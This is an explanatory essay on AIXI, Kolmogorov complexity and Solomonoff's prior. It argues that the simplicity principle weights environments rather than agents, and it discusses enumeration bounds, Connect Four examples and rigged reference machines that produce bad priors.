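# Does AIXI's simplicity principle imply that optimal intelligent agents are simple programs?

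## AIXI, Kolmogorov complexity, and what is being called simple

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict from past observations with the theory of how to choose actions whose effects on reward may arrive much later. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computable rule that might govern them, meaning every rule for which some program always halts with the right answer, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, calls it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

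AIXI's definition fits on one line and gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about the world. Some people conclude that if so short a formula captures the problem of intelligence, the best solution ought to be a short program. Whether that follows depends on what "simple" describes, and in AIXI's mathematics it describes the hypotheses.

### The agent and its environment

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. An environment is the program or probability law that produces these observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history of actions, observations and rewards.

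*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which turns the theory of AIXI into a measure of intelligence, illustrates the agent-environment loop with a coin game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins might be biased, a better policy is to keep count of the results and adjust the guesses.

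The environment includes the goal of the game, so changing the payouts creates a different environment, even if the coins fall exactly as before. This is why "environment" and "problem" mean nearly the same thing in this literature. A program for the environment also describes the problem, because it determines how every candidate policy scores.

### Program length as a measure of complexity

To call one environment simpler than another you need a unit, and the theory uses bits of program. Fix a universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. This is the reference machine, $U$. A program for it is a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts:

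$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ ranges over programs and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits.

Hutter's *Algorithmic complexity* gives two 32-bit strings as examples. The string 01010101010101010101010101010101 is sixteen repetitions of 01, while 11001000011000011101111011101100 presumably has no description shorter than itself. The contrast is a little theoretical at this length, because the instruction to repeat also takes bits, but it is clear for long strings. A program that prints a trillion 0s needs a loop and the number one trillion, which takes about 40 bits to write. A record of a trillion coin tosses will almost certainly need a program of about a trillion bits.

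A description counts only if it picks out a single object. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short but fits a great many numbers, so it does not describe any one of them.

Most strings cannot be compressed by much. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in $2^c$ of these strings has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

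All of this depends on the choice of $U$, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose $U'$ is another universal machine. Somebody can write an interpreter for $U$ that runs on $U'$. Put that interpreter in front of any program for $U$, and the combination outputs the same string on $U'$. The shortest program on $U'$ is therefore at most one interpreter longer than the shortest program on $U$. The same argument runs in the other direction, which gives

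$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

where $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. It depends on the two machines but never on $x$. Mathematicians write such an additive constant as $O(1)$: a number of bits that does not grow with the problem.

The constant may still be large. A constant of 2,000 bits is negligible next to a complexity of one billion bits, but it is 40 times a complexity of fifty bits. Rathmanner and Hutter also acknowledge that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, because the machine's designer can build the string into it. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance confined to contrived machines, and assume a "natural" reference machine without such biases. There is no agreed definition of "natural". Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, ranks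 finding one as the most important open problem about universal induction and probably the hardest.

### Solomonoff's prior

An agent that has seen only a little of its environment will find many hypotheses that fit. Solomonoff's proposal, from 1964, was to keep all of them and to weight each one by its complexity. An environment $\nu$ gets the prior weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to specify than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

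If the reference machine is fed coin tosses in place of a program, the probability that they spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so a short program turns up far more often than a long one. Solomonoff's distribution $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine running on coin tosses prints something that begins with $x$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that, for predicting sequences, this version and the weighted mixture of environments agree up to a multiplicative constant. The weights never add up to more than 1 because the theory uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so tosses that spell out one program cannot also spell out a different one.

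The prior excludes no computable environment, so enough evidence can overturn any initial preference. An agent can still learn a complex environment, but it needs more evidence to do so. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the total gap between the mixture's predictions and those of the true environment $\mu$ by $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI combines this prior with planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version as

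$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment. The machine $U$ runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$.
- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The string $o_1r_1..o_mr_m$ therefore joins the real past, up to cycle $k-1$, to one imagined future.
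- The last sum collects every $q$ that would produce exactly that past and that future. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The total is the weight of the imagined future.
- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the reward the agent would collect in that future.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ averages over what the environment might send back in one cycle, and each $\max_a$ assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. They alternate because the agent sees each answer before it acts again, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.
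- $\arg\max$ returns the action that achieves the maximum, and AIXI takes that action as $a_k$.

AIXI's formula needs no separate term for learning, because programs that contradict the history drop out of the last sum, leaving all the weight on the programs that remain. The formula also covers noisy environments without special treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

As a toy example of the weighting, suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history (AIXI would always have infinitely many). The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 0.2 for going left and nothing for going right. The second is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for right and nothing for left. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left is worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 against 1 for right. AIXI therefore goes right, even though left is the better choice under the simpler hypothesis.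 The calculation doesn't use the length of any program for *choosing* actions.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) first combines many weighted environments into a single mixture environment, then defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. The weights apply to the environments, and the policy is whichever one results from the maximisation.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments, with simple ones weighted more. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it does not collect the most reward in every individual environment.

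### A score for agents

The same average gives a score to any agent at all. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalise it as the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

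The weights tilt the score heavily towards simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the ones at or below 100. The figure of 100 is probably best taken as an illustration. Some such threshold must exist because the weights have a finite sum, but where it falls depends on the reference machine.

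That dependence is more serious for agents than for predictors. When Solomonoff's prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with AIXI, for which no invariance theorem can hold, because an agent learns only about the actions it tries, while a predictor sees the right answer after each mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard example, the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, the prior can be chosen so that the agent starts out nearly certain that it will receive no reward ever again if it departs from that policy even once. The agent then has a strong reason not to test this belief. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a similar result for the intelligence score. Under a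 different universal prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI's one-line definition includes the symbol $U$, and someone who builds $U$ with bad intentions can hide a long policy in it without lengthening the line. The definition's brevity is therefore meaningful only if the description of $U$ counts towards the length and $U$ is itself a simple machine.

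### Four things that might be simple

The word "simple" can describe the environment, the definition of the ideal agent, the program that runs an agent, or the agent's behaviour. One of these can easily be simple while another is complex.

An environment is simple when a short program generates it, as with the coin game.

The definition of the ideal agent is simple if a short text is enough to specify the agent. Hutter sees no reason in advance why ideal rational behaviour should not have a short description, since iterating the map $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly detailed fractals and simple physical laws give rise to complex chemistry. The analogy seems fair for definitions, but the fractal map is also a procedure that a computer can follow to draw the picture, and the AIXI equation is not. Hutter calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm because it is only limit-computable,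 which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually stop changing but cannot signal when they have.

An agent that runs on an actual computer needs a solver, a program that carries out a policy or computes the answer to a problem. Every solver has a length. One agent that Legg and Hutter discuss keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action. It takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It could be written in a few lines of code, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, surely needed far more. Yet Legg and Hutter rank the table-based agent above Deep Blue in universal intelligence, because Deep Blue can only play chess. So a long program does not guarantee a high score, and the measure does not penalize length either.

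Behaviour is the sequence of actions an agent takes. "Always guess one head" is simple behaviour that can be produced by a trivial program or by an elaborate learner that has worked out that the coins are fair. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, running their programs against each other for $n$ cycles reproduces the first $n$ actions. The complexity of the action sequence is therefore at most the agent's complexity plus the environment's, plus the bits needed to write down $n$ and an additive constant, though it can be far lower.

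Of the things in this list, AIXI's simplicity principle applies only to the environment. In the equation, $\ell$ is the length of $q$, the program for a possible world. In the universal intelligence measure, $K$ is the complexity of the environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter say that their definition places no limits on the agent's internal workings. Two agents that act identically in every environment get the same score, even if one program has a thousand bits and the other a million. Some of the confusion may arise because AIXI's knowledge, as Hutter puts it, takes the form of short programs, but these are models of the world, not programs for acting in it.

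### Difficult problems and complex problems

Legg and Hutter also distinguish a problem's complexity from its difficulty. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. As an example of a complex but easy problem, they imagine an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is maximal whatever the agent does. Most agents would have no hope of predicting this environment, but every policy is optimal in it, including one that does nothing. Their measure weights environments by complexity and ignores difficulty because, they say, Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, applies to hypotheses about the environment and not to good solutions to it.

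So the literature on AIXI itself distinguishes the two quantities, and the example shows that a complex problem can have a simple solution. The argument from AIXI to simple intelligence holds only if the opposite never occurs, meaning that every environment with a short program also has a good policy with a short program.

A short program can play chess optimally by searching every possible continuation of the game. It would never finish on any physical computer, but running time doesn't affect $K$, which measures only program length. Hutter points out that algorithmic information theory, the field that studies $K$, mostly neglects computation time, and that playing chess optimally is trivial without limits on that time. So chess is not a counterexample, at least in this setting, even though its rules fit on a page or two and strong chess programs have been large.

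One could argue that optimal agents are short programs either from AIXI's preference for simple environments or from the short definition of the ideal agent. The first argument looks weaker, since a preference for simple environments doesn't penalize long policies. The second is more promising, because a text that specifies the best policy does, in some sense, already describe it.

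## The argument that a simply described problem has a simple solution

In steps, the argument from a short definition of intelligence to a short intelligent program is:

1. The problem of intelligence has a short problem description, which fixes the candidate agents and the score each one gets.
2. The candidates and their scores settle which agent is best.
3. So the problem description, with the instruction "find the best one" added, describes the best agent.
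4. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of any description of it.
5. Therefore an optimal agent must be a short program.

Step 4 is true only of descriptions that a computer can use to produce the object they describe. "Find the best one" is an instruction in English, and somebody has to show that a program can follow it. The problem with Step 5 is that it moves from the one best agent that the description picks out to any agent that scores equally well.

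The first gap closes if there are finitely many candidates and a program can compute each one's score. The argument is then a theorem with a short proof.

### The proof for finite problems

Suppose one program lists all the candidates and stops, and another takes a candidate and returns its score as a fraction. This procedure finds a best candidate:

1. Score the first candidate on the list and store it with its score.
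2. Score the next candidate. If it does strictly better than the stored one, store it instead.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list ends, then print the stored candidate and halt.

The program always halts, because the list is finite and each score takes a finite time to compute. No candidate beats the one it prints. If several tie for best, it prints the first, because a later candidate must do strictly better to replace it. The scores need to be exact because a computer can always determine whether two fractions are equal, but it might never finish comparing two endless decimals digit by digit.

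The procedure's length is the combined length of the listing program, the scoring program and a loop that is the same for every problem. The number of candidates affects its running time but not its length. So some best candidate is at most as complex as the problem description, plus a constant for the loop.

Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, uses this enumeration to explain why regular shapes are so common in nature. Many natural shapes minimise an energy or solve some other optimisation problem, and the physical laws behind these problems are short. Dingle sorts the whole list from best to worst, which gives a bound for every candidate and not only for the winner:

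$$K(x_r \mid n) \le K(\mathcal{X} \mid n) + K(f) + K(r \mid n) + O(1)$$

- $n$ is the size of the problem, such as the number of bits in a string. The bar means "given": $K(x \mid n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it receives $n$ as a free input.
- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of candidates. The set of all $n$-bit strings costs only a constant number of bits once $n$ is given, even though a typical member costs about $n$ bits. A set of $M$ strings picked at random is expensive, at about $Mn$ bits, because a program has to spell out each of them.
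- $f$ is the scoring rule. Dingle counts polynomials and equations such as $F = ma$ as simple, because a program of fixed size computes them. A rule that contains a random $n$-bit string costs about $n$ bits.
- $r$ is the candidate's rank, with $r = 1$ for the best. Rank 1 costs almost nothing, and the thousandth-best candidate costs about ten bits more, plus a little overhead.
- $O(1)$ covers the code that sorts the list and joins the parts together.

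In Dingle's example, the candidates are all $n$-bit strings and the score is the number of 1s. The bound correctly implies that the best string is simple, since that string is just $n$ 1s. Dingle says that computing time is irrelevant for his purposes, even if listing the candidates takes exponentially long.

The bound is useful only if the problem is simpler than its candidate solutions. Dingle mentions the assignment problem, in which $n$ people have to fill $n$ jobs and a table gives each person's suitability for each job. With 100 people, the table has 10,000 entries. If each entry is a random bit, describing the problem takes about 10,000 bits, but any assignment of 100 people to 100 jobs can be written in about 525 bits. The theorem is still true here, but its bound is too loose to be informative. The same happens when the candidates are shorter than the loop.

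Dingle points out that, by the same reasoning, the worst candidate is simple too, since "the last one" is as short a description as "the first one". A simple candidate can also come somewhere in the middle of the list, so a program's shortness is no evidence that it is good.

A solution with low Kolmogorov complexity may not look simple either. Dingle accepts that an optimum could appear random, but thinks this is unlikely in most natural systems because ordinary physical scoring rules probably don't contain a universal computer. He names chaotic systems as a possible exception. His reasoning doesn't apply to AIXI, whose environments include every computable one. For example, an environment could reward the agent for guessing the next output of a short pseudorandom number generator. The best sequence of actions would look random, even though a short program could generate it.

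### Applying the proof to agents

For an agent, the candidate solutions are policies. Suppose the agent runs for $m$ cycles in a known environment $\mu$ with finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and all of the environment's probabilities and rewards are rational numbers. A policy is then a finite table with one action for every possible history.

These tables get large very quickly. With two actions, two possible responses from the environment and ten cycles, there are $1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^9 = 349{,}525$ histories after which the agent has to act, so there are $2^{349{,}525}$ deterministic policies. A typical one has a complexity of about 349,525 bits. The enumeration would compute the expected reward of every policy and print the first one with the highest expected reward.

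A planner can reach an equally good policy with much less work by starting from the last cycle. Write $V(h)$ for the most reward that the agent can still expect after the history $h$:

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\mu(o,r \mid h,a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ and reward $r$ if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. The value is zero once all $m$ cycles are over. For each history before the last cycle, the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward, and that expected reward is the history's value. It then uses these values to choose actions for the cycle before, and so on back to the first. The AIXI equation alternates maximising and averaging in the same way, but it sums over programs where the planner uses a single known environment.

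The planner needs the environment's program, the number $m$ and the code for the formula. So there is an optimal policy $\pi^*$ with

$$K(\pi^*) \le K(\mu) + K(m) + O(1)$$

Specifying a lifetime of a million cycles adds about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The policy is barely more complex than the environment, even though its table would be too large to write down.

The requirement that we know the environment is less strict than it sounds, because a mixture of several environments is itself an environment. In the two-coin guessing game, suppose both coins have the same chance of heads, which is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. At first, "one head" wins with probability 0.37 and "two heads" with probability 0.32, so the planner guesses "one head". If both coins then land heads, the probabilities change to 0.35 and 0.54, and the planner switches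 to "two heads". It therefore learns from experience, and its program is longer only by the nine possible values and their weights.

This stops short of AIXI, which mixes infinitely many environments and whose expected rewards no program can compute exactly.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. About 4.5 trillion positions can come up in play. A rough count shows that this is plausible. A column holds from zero to six discs in two colours, which allows 127 arrangements, so seven columns allow $127^7$, or about 530 trillion. Because the players alternate, their disc counts never differ by more than one, which leaves roughly 70 trillion. Many of these are impossible because the game would already have ended with an earlier line of four.

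One perfect player is a table that holds a best move for every position. If the table lists the moves in a fixed order, it doesn't need to store the positions. Three bits are enough to identify one of seven columns, so the table takes about 13.5 trillion bits, or 1.7 terabytes.

Another perfect player is a program that searches. It contains the rules, a test for four in a line, and a function that tries each legal move and calls itself on the resulting position. A move wins if it leaves the opponent in a lost position. If no move wins, the program looks for a draw. The program fits in about thirty lines of code, or perhaps 10,000 bits.

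If both players choose the leftmost column whenever several moves are equally good, they will make the same move in every position. They then carry out the same policy, although the table is more than a billion times longer than the search program. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is only about 10,000 bits, because a slightly longer version of the search program can print it, though someone who found the table without any explanation might see no pattern in it. A table of the same size filled with random moves would have no description nearly as short.

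The score here is the result against the best possible opponent, whereas the planner above averaged over chance events. This difference changes one line of the program. This naive search would be very slow, but that does not affect $K$.

### Who has argued this way

Hutter makes a careful version of the argument by comparing intelligence to fractals and to turbulence, a chaotic phenomenon that has very simple models. He expects a model of *human* intelligence to be messy, but thinks that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and that mathematics can describe such behaviour completely. In his account, the definition of intelligence need not list abilities such as reasoning, planning and creativity, because an agent needs them to do well in a wide range of environments.

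Hutter also says that an "essentially unique" agent follows from the definition. This claim is close to step 3 of the argument, but he doesn't conclude that anyone can write this agent as a short, runnable program.

The fractal analogy has a further limit. *Complexity and Intelligence* explains that the Mandelbrot set, the fractal produced by Hutter's example equation, is simple as a whole, but a particular swirl in it is not, because describing the swirl also requires saying where it is. The essay makes the same point about finding the Earth in a big universe, which it compares to giving directions to a single grain of sand rather than to a city.

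That point is a reply to another argument for simple AI, which some people have made on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. They reason that if the laws of physics are short, and the universe will one day contain a powerful AI, then "run the universe for long enough" is a short description of the AI. But that describes the whole universe, and specifying where the AI is in it could take a great many more bits. The enumeration proof doesn't need those extra bits, because "the first candidate with the highest score" picks out one object without giving its location.

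The claim that a problem's description already contains its solution appears almost word for word in the LessWrong discussion of Wei Dai's 2010 post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Wei Dai was writing about human values, and argued that an agent with complex values could still create a simple future if one of its simple values mattered far more to it than the rest once it had enormous resources. He added in passing that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes.

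A commenter whom others in the discussion call Tim took up that second point, writing that the simple goal of winning at Go leads to an explosion of complexity in the programs that play it. One reply was that this can't be right if "complex" means Kolmogorov complexity. With finitely many outcomes, a program can check them all and pick the best, so the complexity of the best outcome is at most that of the set of outcomes plus that of the goal, plus a constant, which is Dingle's bound for $r = 1$.

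Tim was not convinced. He said that filling the universe with anything would require interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and the defeat of any rival civilisations, and he asked for a simple method of doing those things. A later reply suggested that he was using "complex" to mean "difficult", and added that any specification of a problem also specifies its solution. Both sides had a point, because the best plan for conquering a galaxy could have a short description that wouldn't help anyone carry it out.

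Another participant offered the four-colour theorem as a counterexample. The theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, is easy to state, but its known proofs are very complicated. The reply was that a short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. Since a proof exists, the program eventually finds one and stops, so the first proof it finds has low Kolmogorov complexity. The argument therefore also covers some infinite sets of candidates. The search works because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. It would not work for "the best" member of an infinite set, because something better might always come later.

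The theorem needs its condition that the score be computable, as a version of the puzzle about the smallest number that no English sentence of under ten thousand words can describe shows. The phrase "the smallest number with a Kolmogorov complexity above a million bits" is short and picks out exactly one number, but by definition every program that prints that number is longer than a million bits. A short program can't find it by enumerating numbers and computing $K$ for each, because no program can compute $K$.

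A different LessWrong commenter applied the argument directly to intelligence, claiming that general AI has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program could run an intelligence test on every possible program for some huge number of steps and return the one that did best. Others objected that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence contains $K$, which no program can compute, and that a test reflecting human values might need many more bits. They also cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other on average if all problems are equally likely. The commenter answered that problems are not equally likely, since simpler environments get more weight, and that there is a computable version of the test, which generates environments as random programs.

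If the test is fixed and computable, and the candidates' length and running time are limited, the enumeration proof applies and the commenter is right. The limits can be enormous without adding much to the program's length, since a number like a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$) has a short description. The program returns the candidate that scores best on the test. If the test uses the same thousand environments every time, that candidate may do very well in those environments and badly elsewhere. For the winner to be intelligent in general, the test has to measure general intelligence, and whoever writes the test has to include that measure in its description.

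### Some optimal solutions or all of them

The original claim in Wei Dai's discussion was that no simple problem has a complex solution. This is false, and another comment gave a counterexample, which is to find a value of $x$ at which $\sin(x)$ is zero. Every whole-number multiple of $\pi$ is a correct answer to this short problem. Some of these answers are simple, such as zero and $\pi$ itself, which has endless digits but a short program to print them. But $k\pi$ is also an answer when $k$ is a random thousand-digit number, and specifying that answer takes about 3,300 bits.

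The commenter who had made the claim withdrew it and proposed instead that there are "no simple problems whose only solutions are complex". The enumeration proves this for finite problems with a computable score. Step 5 of the argument, which contains the word "must", is the version the commenter withdrew.

The more optimal solutions a problem has, the more they can differ in complexity. Suppose that $m$ candidates tie for first place. Dingle orders tied candidates by their position in the original list, so they take ranks 1 to $m$, and the term $K(r \mid n)$, the number of bits needed to specify one of these ranks, is at most about $\log_2 m$. The most complex optimal solution therefore needs at most about $\log_2 m$ bits more than the problem description. It also needs at least about $\log_2 m$ bits in total, because there are fewer than $m$ programs shorter than that.

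If there is only one optimal solution ($m = 1$), it has to be simple, and "must" is correct. A thousand tied solutions make little difference, because specifying one of them takes only about ten more bits. Legg and Hutter describe an environment at the other extreme, where the reward is maximal whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including the most complex one in the table of all policies.

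Connect Four is somewhere in between. A player who will lose against good play can drop a disc in any open column, because every move loses. If one position in ten allows a free choice between two best moves, those choices could encode 450 billion random bits, and the player would still be perfect.

If "solver" means the text of a program, the optimal solver is never unique. For example, a comment, which the computer ignores, containing a million random digits could be added to the thirty-line Connect Four program. The new text would have a complexity of over three million bits, but the program would play exactly as before. So "every optimal solver is simple" is false of program texts for any problem that has a solver. The padded program's policy is just as simple as before, because the $K$ of a policy is the length of the shortest program that carries it out.

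Policies can also contain padding, because a policy gives an action for every history, including histories that contain actions it would never take. In the ten-cycle example, an agent that follows one fixed policy can encounter at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^9 = 1{,}023$ of the 349,525 histories. The other 348,502 entries in its table can contain anything without changing its expected reward from the start, which is the score in AIXI's theory. If a policy also had to act optimally after histories it would never reach, as the backward planner does, only the real ties would remain.

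This matters if someone finds an optimal policy by a method that doesn't select for short ones. In the ten-cycle example, a policy picked at random from all the optimal ones has less than a one in a thousand chance of having complexity below 348,492 bits.

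## What "simple" means when it is measured by program length

The enumeration proof shows that a finite problem with a short description and a computable score has an optimal solution of low Kolmogorov complexity. Low $K$ does not guarantee that the program has a tidy design, that an engineer could read and understand it, or that a small team could find it in a few years, though the word "simple" may suggest all of these.

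### Short, regular, understandable, easy to find

The first trillion digits of pi show no visible pattern, but they have a short description because a few lines of code can compute them. An ordinary file-compression program looks for repeated passages and for digits that occur more often than others. It finds neither in pi, so it needs about 3.3 bits per digit, as it would for random digits, and the compressed size overestimates the sequence's complexity by a factor of roughly a billion. Dingle warns that an optimum with low $K$ could still look random in the same way.

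Something with a short description can also be hard to understand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases, which a computer then checked. Some mathematicians complained that nobody could check the cases by hand and that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough. A short program could search through all possible proofs and output the first one that proves the theorem. That proof would therefore have low $K$, but it may well be less readable than Appel and Haken's, since it only has to pass a mechanical check. A phone book, by contrast, is easy to understand but has no description much shorter than itself.

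Suppose someone multiplies two random 300-digit primes and publishes the product. Given the product, the primes are simple, because a few lines of code can print them by trying every possible divisor. But that code would run for far longer than the age of the universe. So researchers could know that a short optimal program exists and still be unable to find it, or to understand it even if they had it.

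### A machine with the answer built in

These examples all assume a fixed reference machine. Someone who wanted a 13.5-trillion-bit Connect Four table of random moves to count as simple could design a machine $U'$ that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, $U'$ prints the table and halts. If it is 0, $U'$ runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine $U$. The table now has a one-bit program, and the shortest program for anything else is at most one bit longer than it was on $U$. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 13.5 trillion bits.

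The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the theorem's reassurance depends on whether we fix the machines or the string first. For two fixed machines, the complexity per bit converges to the same value as the string grows. But if we fix the string and then choose the machines, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case applies to the optimal policy for a given problem.

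The designer of $U'$ has not got rid of any bits, though. For any policy $\pi$,

$$K_U(\pi) \le K_{U'}(\pi) + K_U(U')$$

where $K_U(U')$ is the length of an interpreter that runs programs for $U'$ on $U$. The random table has about 13.5 trillion bits on the left and one bit in the first term on the right, so the interpreter has to supply the rest. Anyone who wanted to run the one-bit program would first have to build or download the machine.

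### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

For AIXI, the reference machine also sets the weights of the environments, so it helps determine which policy is optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter study how badly the choice of machine can affect AIXI, and construct two universal priors.

They call the first the indifference prior. It applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and, in the simplest case, two actions. The rigged machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as switches, one per cycle. When a cycle's switch is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it. All switch settings are $m$ bits long and therefore have the same weight, so the machine is as likely to swap an action as to leave it alone. Both actions then lead to exactly the same mixture of futures, so every policy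 is optimal, including the incompressible ones, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

The second is the dogmatic prior, the one that keeps AIXI to a chosen policy $\pi$. Leike and Hutter build it from the ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$, and an environment $\nu$ that imitates $\xi$ until the agent first departs from $\pi$ and gives no reward after that. They mix the two:

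$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\nu$ starts with 100 times the weight of $\xi$. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two make identical predictions, so its observations can't change that ratio. If rewards add up to at most 1, departing from $\pi$ has an expected reward of less than 0.01, because the agent is 99% sure that it would get nothing. So AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as the expected reward of $\pi$ under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01.

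Even a very poor policy can meet that standard. Leike and Hutter consider a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI with a prior that keeps it following this policy also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that tossed a coin would get half.

AIXI can therefore get a nearly minimal intelligence score if the dogmatic prior keeps it following a policy that has such a score. The same result is possible without changing AIXI, if the test puts almost all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward.

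Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a kind of optimality that doesn't depend on the weights. It means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that seems to beat it, there is a computable environment that gives the policy full reward forever and the rival nothing once their choices first differ.

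They trace the problem to a lack of exploration, which leaves the prior's biases in place permanently. With added exploration, an agent called BayesExp comes to perform optimally on average whatever universal prior it uses. But it takes exploratory actions even when it expects them to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where no action earns much, because earning little is then optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

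When AIXI has a finite lifetime, the dogmatic prior can make it follow any policy, including a table of random moves. AIXI's behaviour is therefore not simple on every reference machine. This doesn't contradict the bound for finite problems, because a prior that makes AIXI follow a random table has to contain that table, which makes the problem description as long as the table.

### Are natural machines close enough?

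One obvious reply is that nobody would use such machines, and that the natural ones differ very little. I think this is mostly right about the size of solvers. Some evidence comes from John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language whose programs are strings of bits. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes a little over 200 bits. Interpreters for other small languages are probably somewhat longer, but a few thousand bits would make little difference to an agent whose program takes a million. The reply is weaker for smaller solvers, and a claim that the best agent fits in 500 bits would mean little unless the machine were specified.

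Tromp's figure does not establish which machines are natural, because it measures a language by its own standard. A rigged machine can do even better on that test, since its designer can make its interpreter for itself one bit long. Requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate and some trusted machine only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine, as Leike and Hutter note. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by letting machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely. He looked for each machine's long-run share of time, but no stable set of shares exists. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sees no principled way to single out one machine, and reports that Solomonoff himself came to accept the choice as subjective prior information.

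Nor does being close to a natural machine protect AIXI. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the interpreters for their two constructions:

| Rigged machine | Bits to run it on the ordinary machine $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
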